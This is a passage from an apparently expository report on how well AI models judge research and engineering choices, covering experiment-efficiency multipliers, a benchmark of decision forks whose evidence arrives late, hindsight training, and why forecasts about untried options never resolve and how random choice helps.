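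Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it chose experiments more efficiently than the experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, clear feedback, and scoring an attempt typically took less than ten minutes. A model with a wrong idea could find out and try something else. On four tasks, they withheld both the scores and the scoring method from the models. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores. Still, both multipliers fell by more than half, as one would expect if much of the skill lies in reacting to results.

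The researchers also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier experiments in the same series and their scores. They divided each error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Guessing that nothing would change gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation alone would cause an error of at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030.

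*The Tasteful Agent* comes closer to the problem of late consequences because it varies how late the deciding evidence appears. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched records of software and research agents for forks, points where an agent could go in two directions and the record later showed which was better. They gave 14 models the record up to each fork and asked them to choose. Each model answered every question twice, with the options in both orders, and had to be right both times, so guessing would score 25%.

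The models averaged 62.3% when something already in the record ruled out one direction, but only 21.0% when the evidence appeared after more work. Giving two of the models more time to reason made almost no difference, although they reasoned longest about the forks they were worst at. These results are direct evidence that a judge's foresight is more limited the later the consequences appear, even within a single piece of work.

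The low scores probably make the models look worse than they are in general, because many of the forks came from places where an agent had made a tempting mistake, and the researchers removed questions that every checking model could answer from the wording alone. The drop in scores from early to late evidence is more informative than how low the scores are.

Pan and colleagues then used hindsight to train a model. A teacher model was given the better direction and wrote out reasons for choosing it. The student model learned to produce the same reasoning without being given the answer. The student's score on new tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%.

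They also gave the student's choices as advice to an agent working on 41 new tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%, not far below the 39.0% it reached with perfect advice. But the researchers had found the forks in earlier attempts at the same tasks, so the advice also revealed where the important choices would come. Someone judging patch A on the first afternoon doesn't have that information, and may not realise that the clean-up routine is an important choice.

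### Forecasts that never resolve

To choose between patches A and B, a judge must forecast what will happen if the company installs A and what will happen if it installs B. The company installs only one, so it can never check the other forecast. Athey and colleagues describe each case as having two potential results, Y(1) and Y(0), only one of which occurs.

Pan and colleagues could avoid this problem when they had several attempts at the same task, some in each direction. A developer can do the same with anything it can restart from a saved copy, but not with a company, which can't repeat a year to try each patch.

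A judge's mistakes can persist because the results that would reveal them are missing. Suppose a judge thinks a sound new patch has a 90% chance of filling the disk. The company believes the forecast and installs something else, so it never learns that the patch was sound. The judge may keep rejecting good patches of this kind despite an excellent record on the forecasts that could be checked.

The results that do arrive can also mislead. Suppose half of all companies are growing fast and have a 38% chance of a full disk with patch A, while the other half are growing slowly and have a 2% chance. The average risk is 20%, but if only slow-growing companies install the patch, a judge trained on the results will learn that the risk is 2%. It will correctly value the patch at 8 for those companies. If it also assumes a 2% risk for a fast-growing company, it will score the patch at 8 when it is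 worth −28.

Choosing at random in a few cases fixes both problems. Suppose 1,000 companies need a patch and 5% of them choose between A and B by coin flip. About 25 will install A, and about five of their disks will fill. If the risk were really 2%, we would expect only 0.5 full disks, so the developer would soon have good reason to doubt the judge. Installing A instead of B loses 17 points on average, so the 25 companies lose 425 points in total, which is less than half a point for each of the 1,000.

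The results would still take six months to arrive, and 25 installations reveal little about rare disasters.
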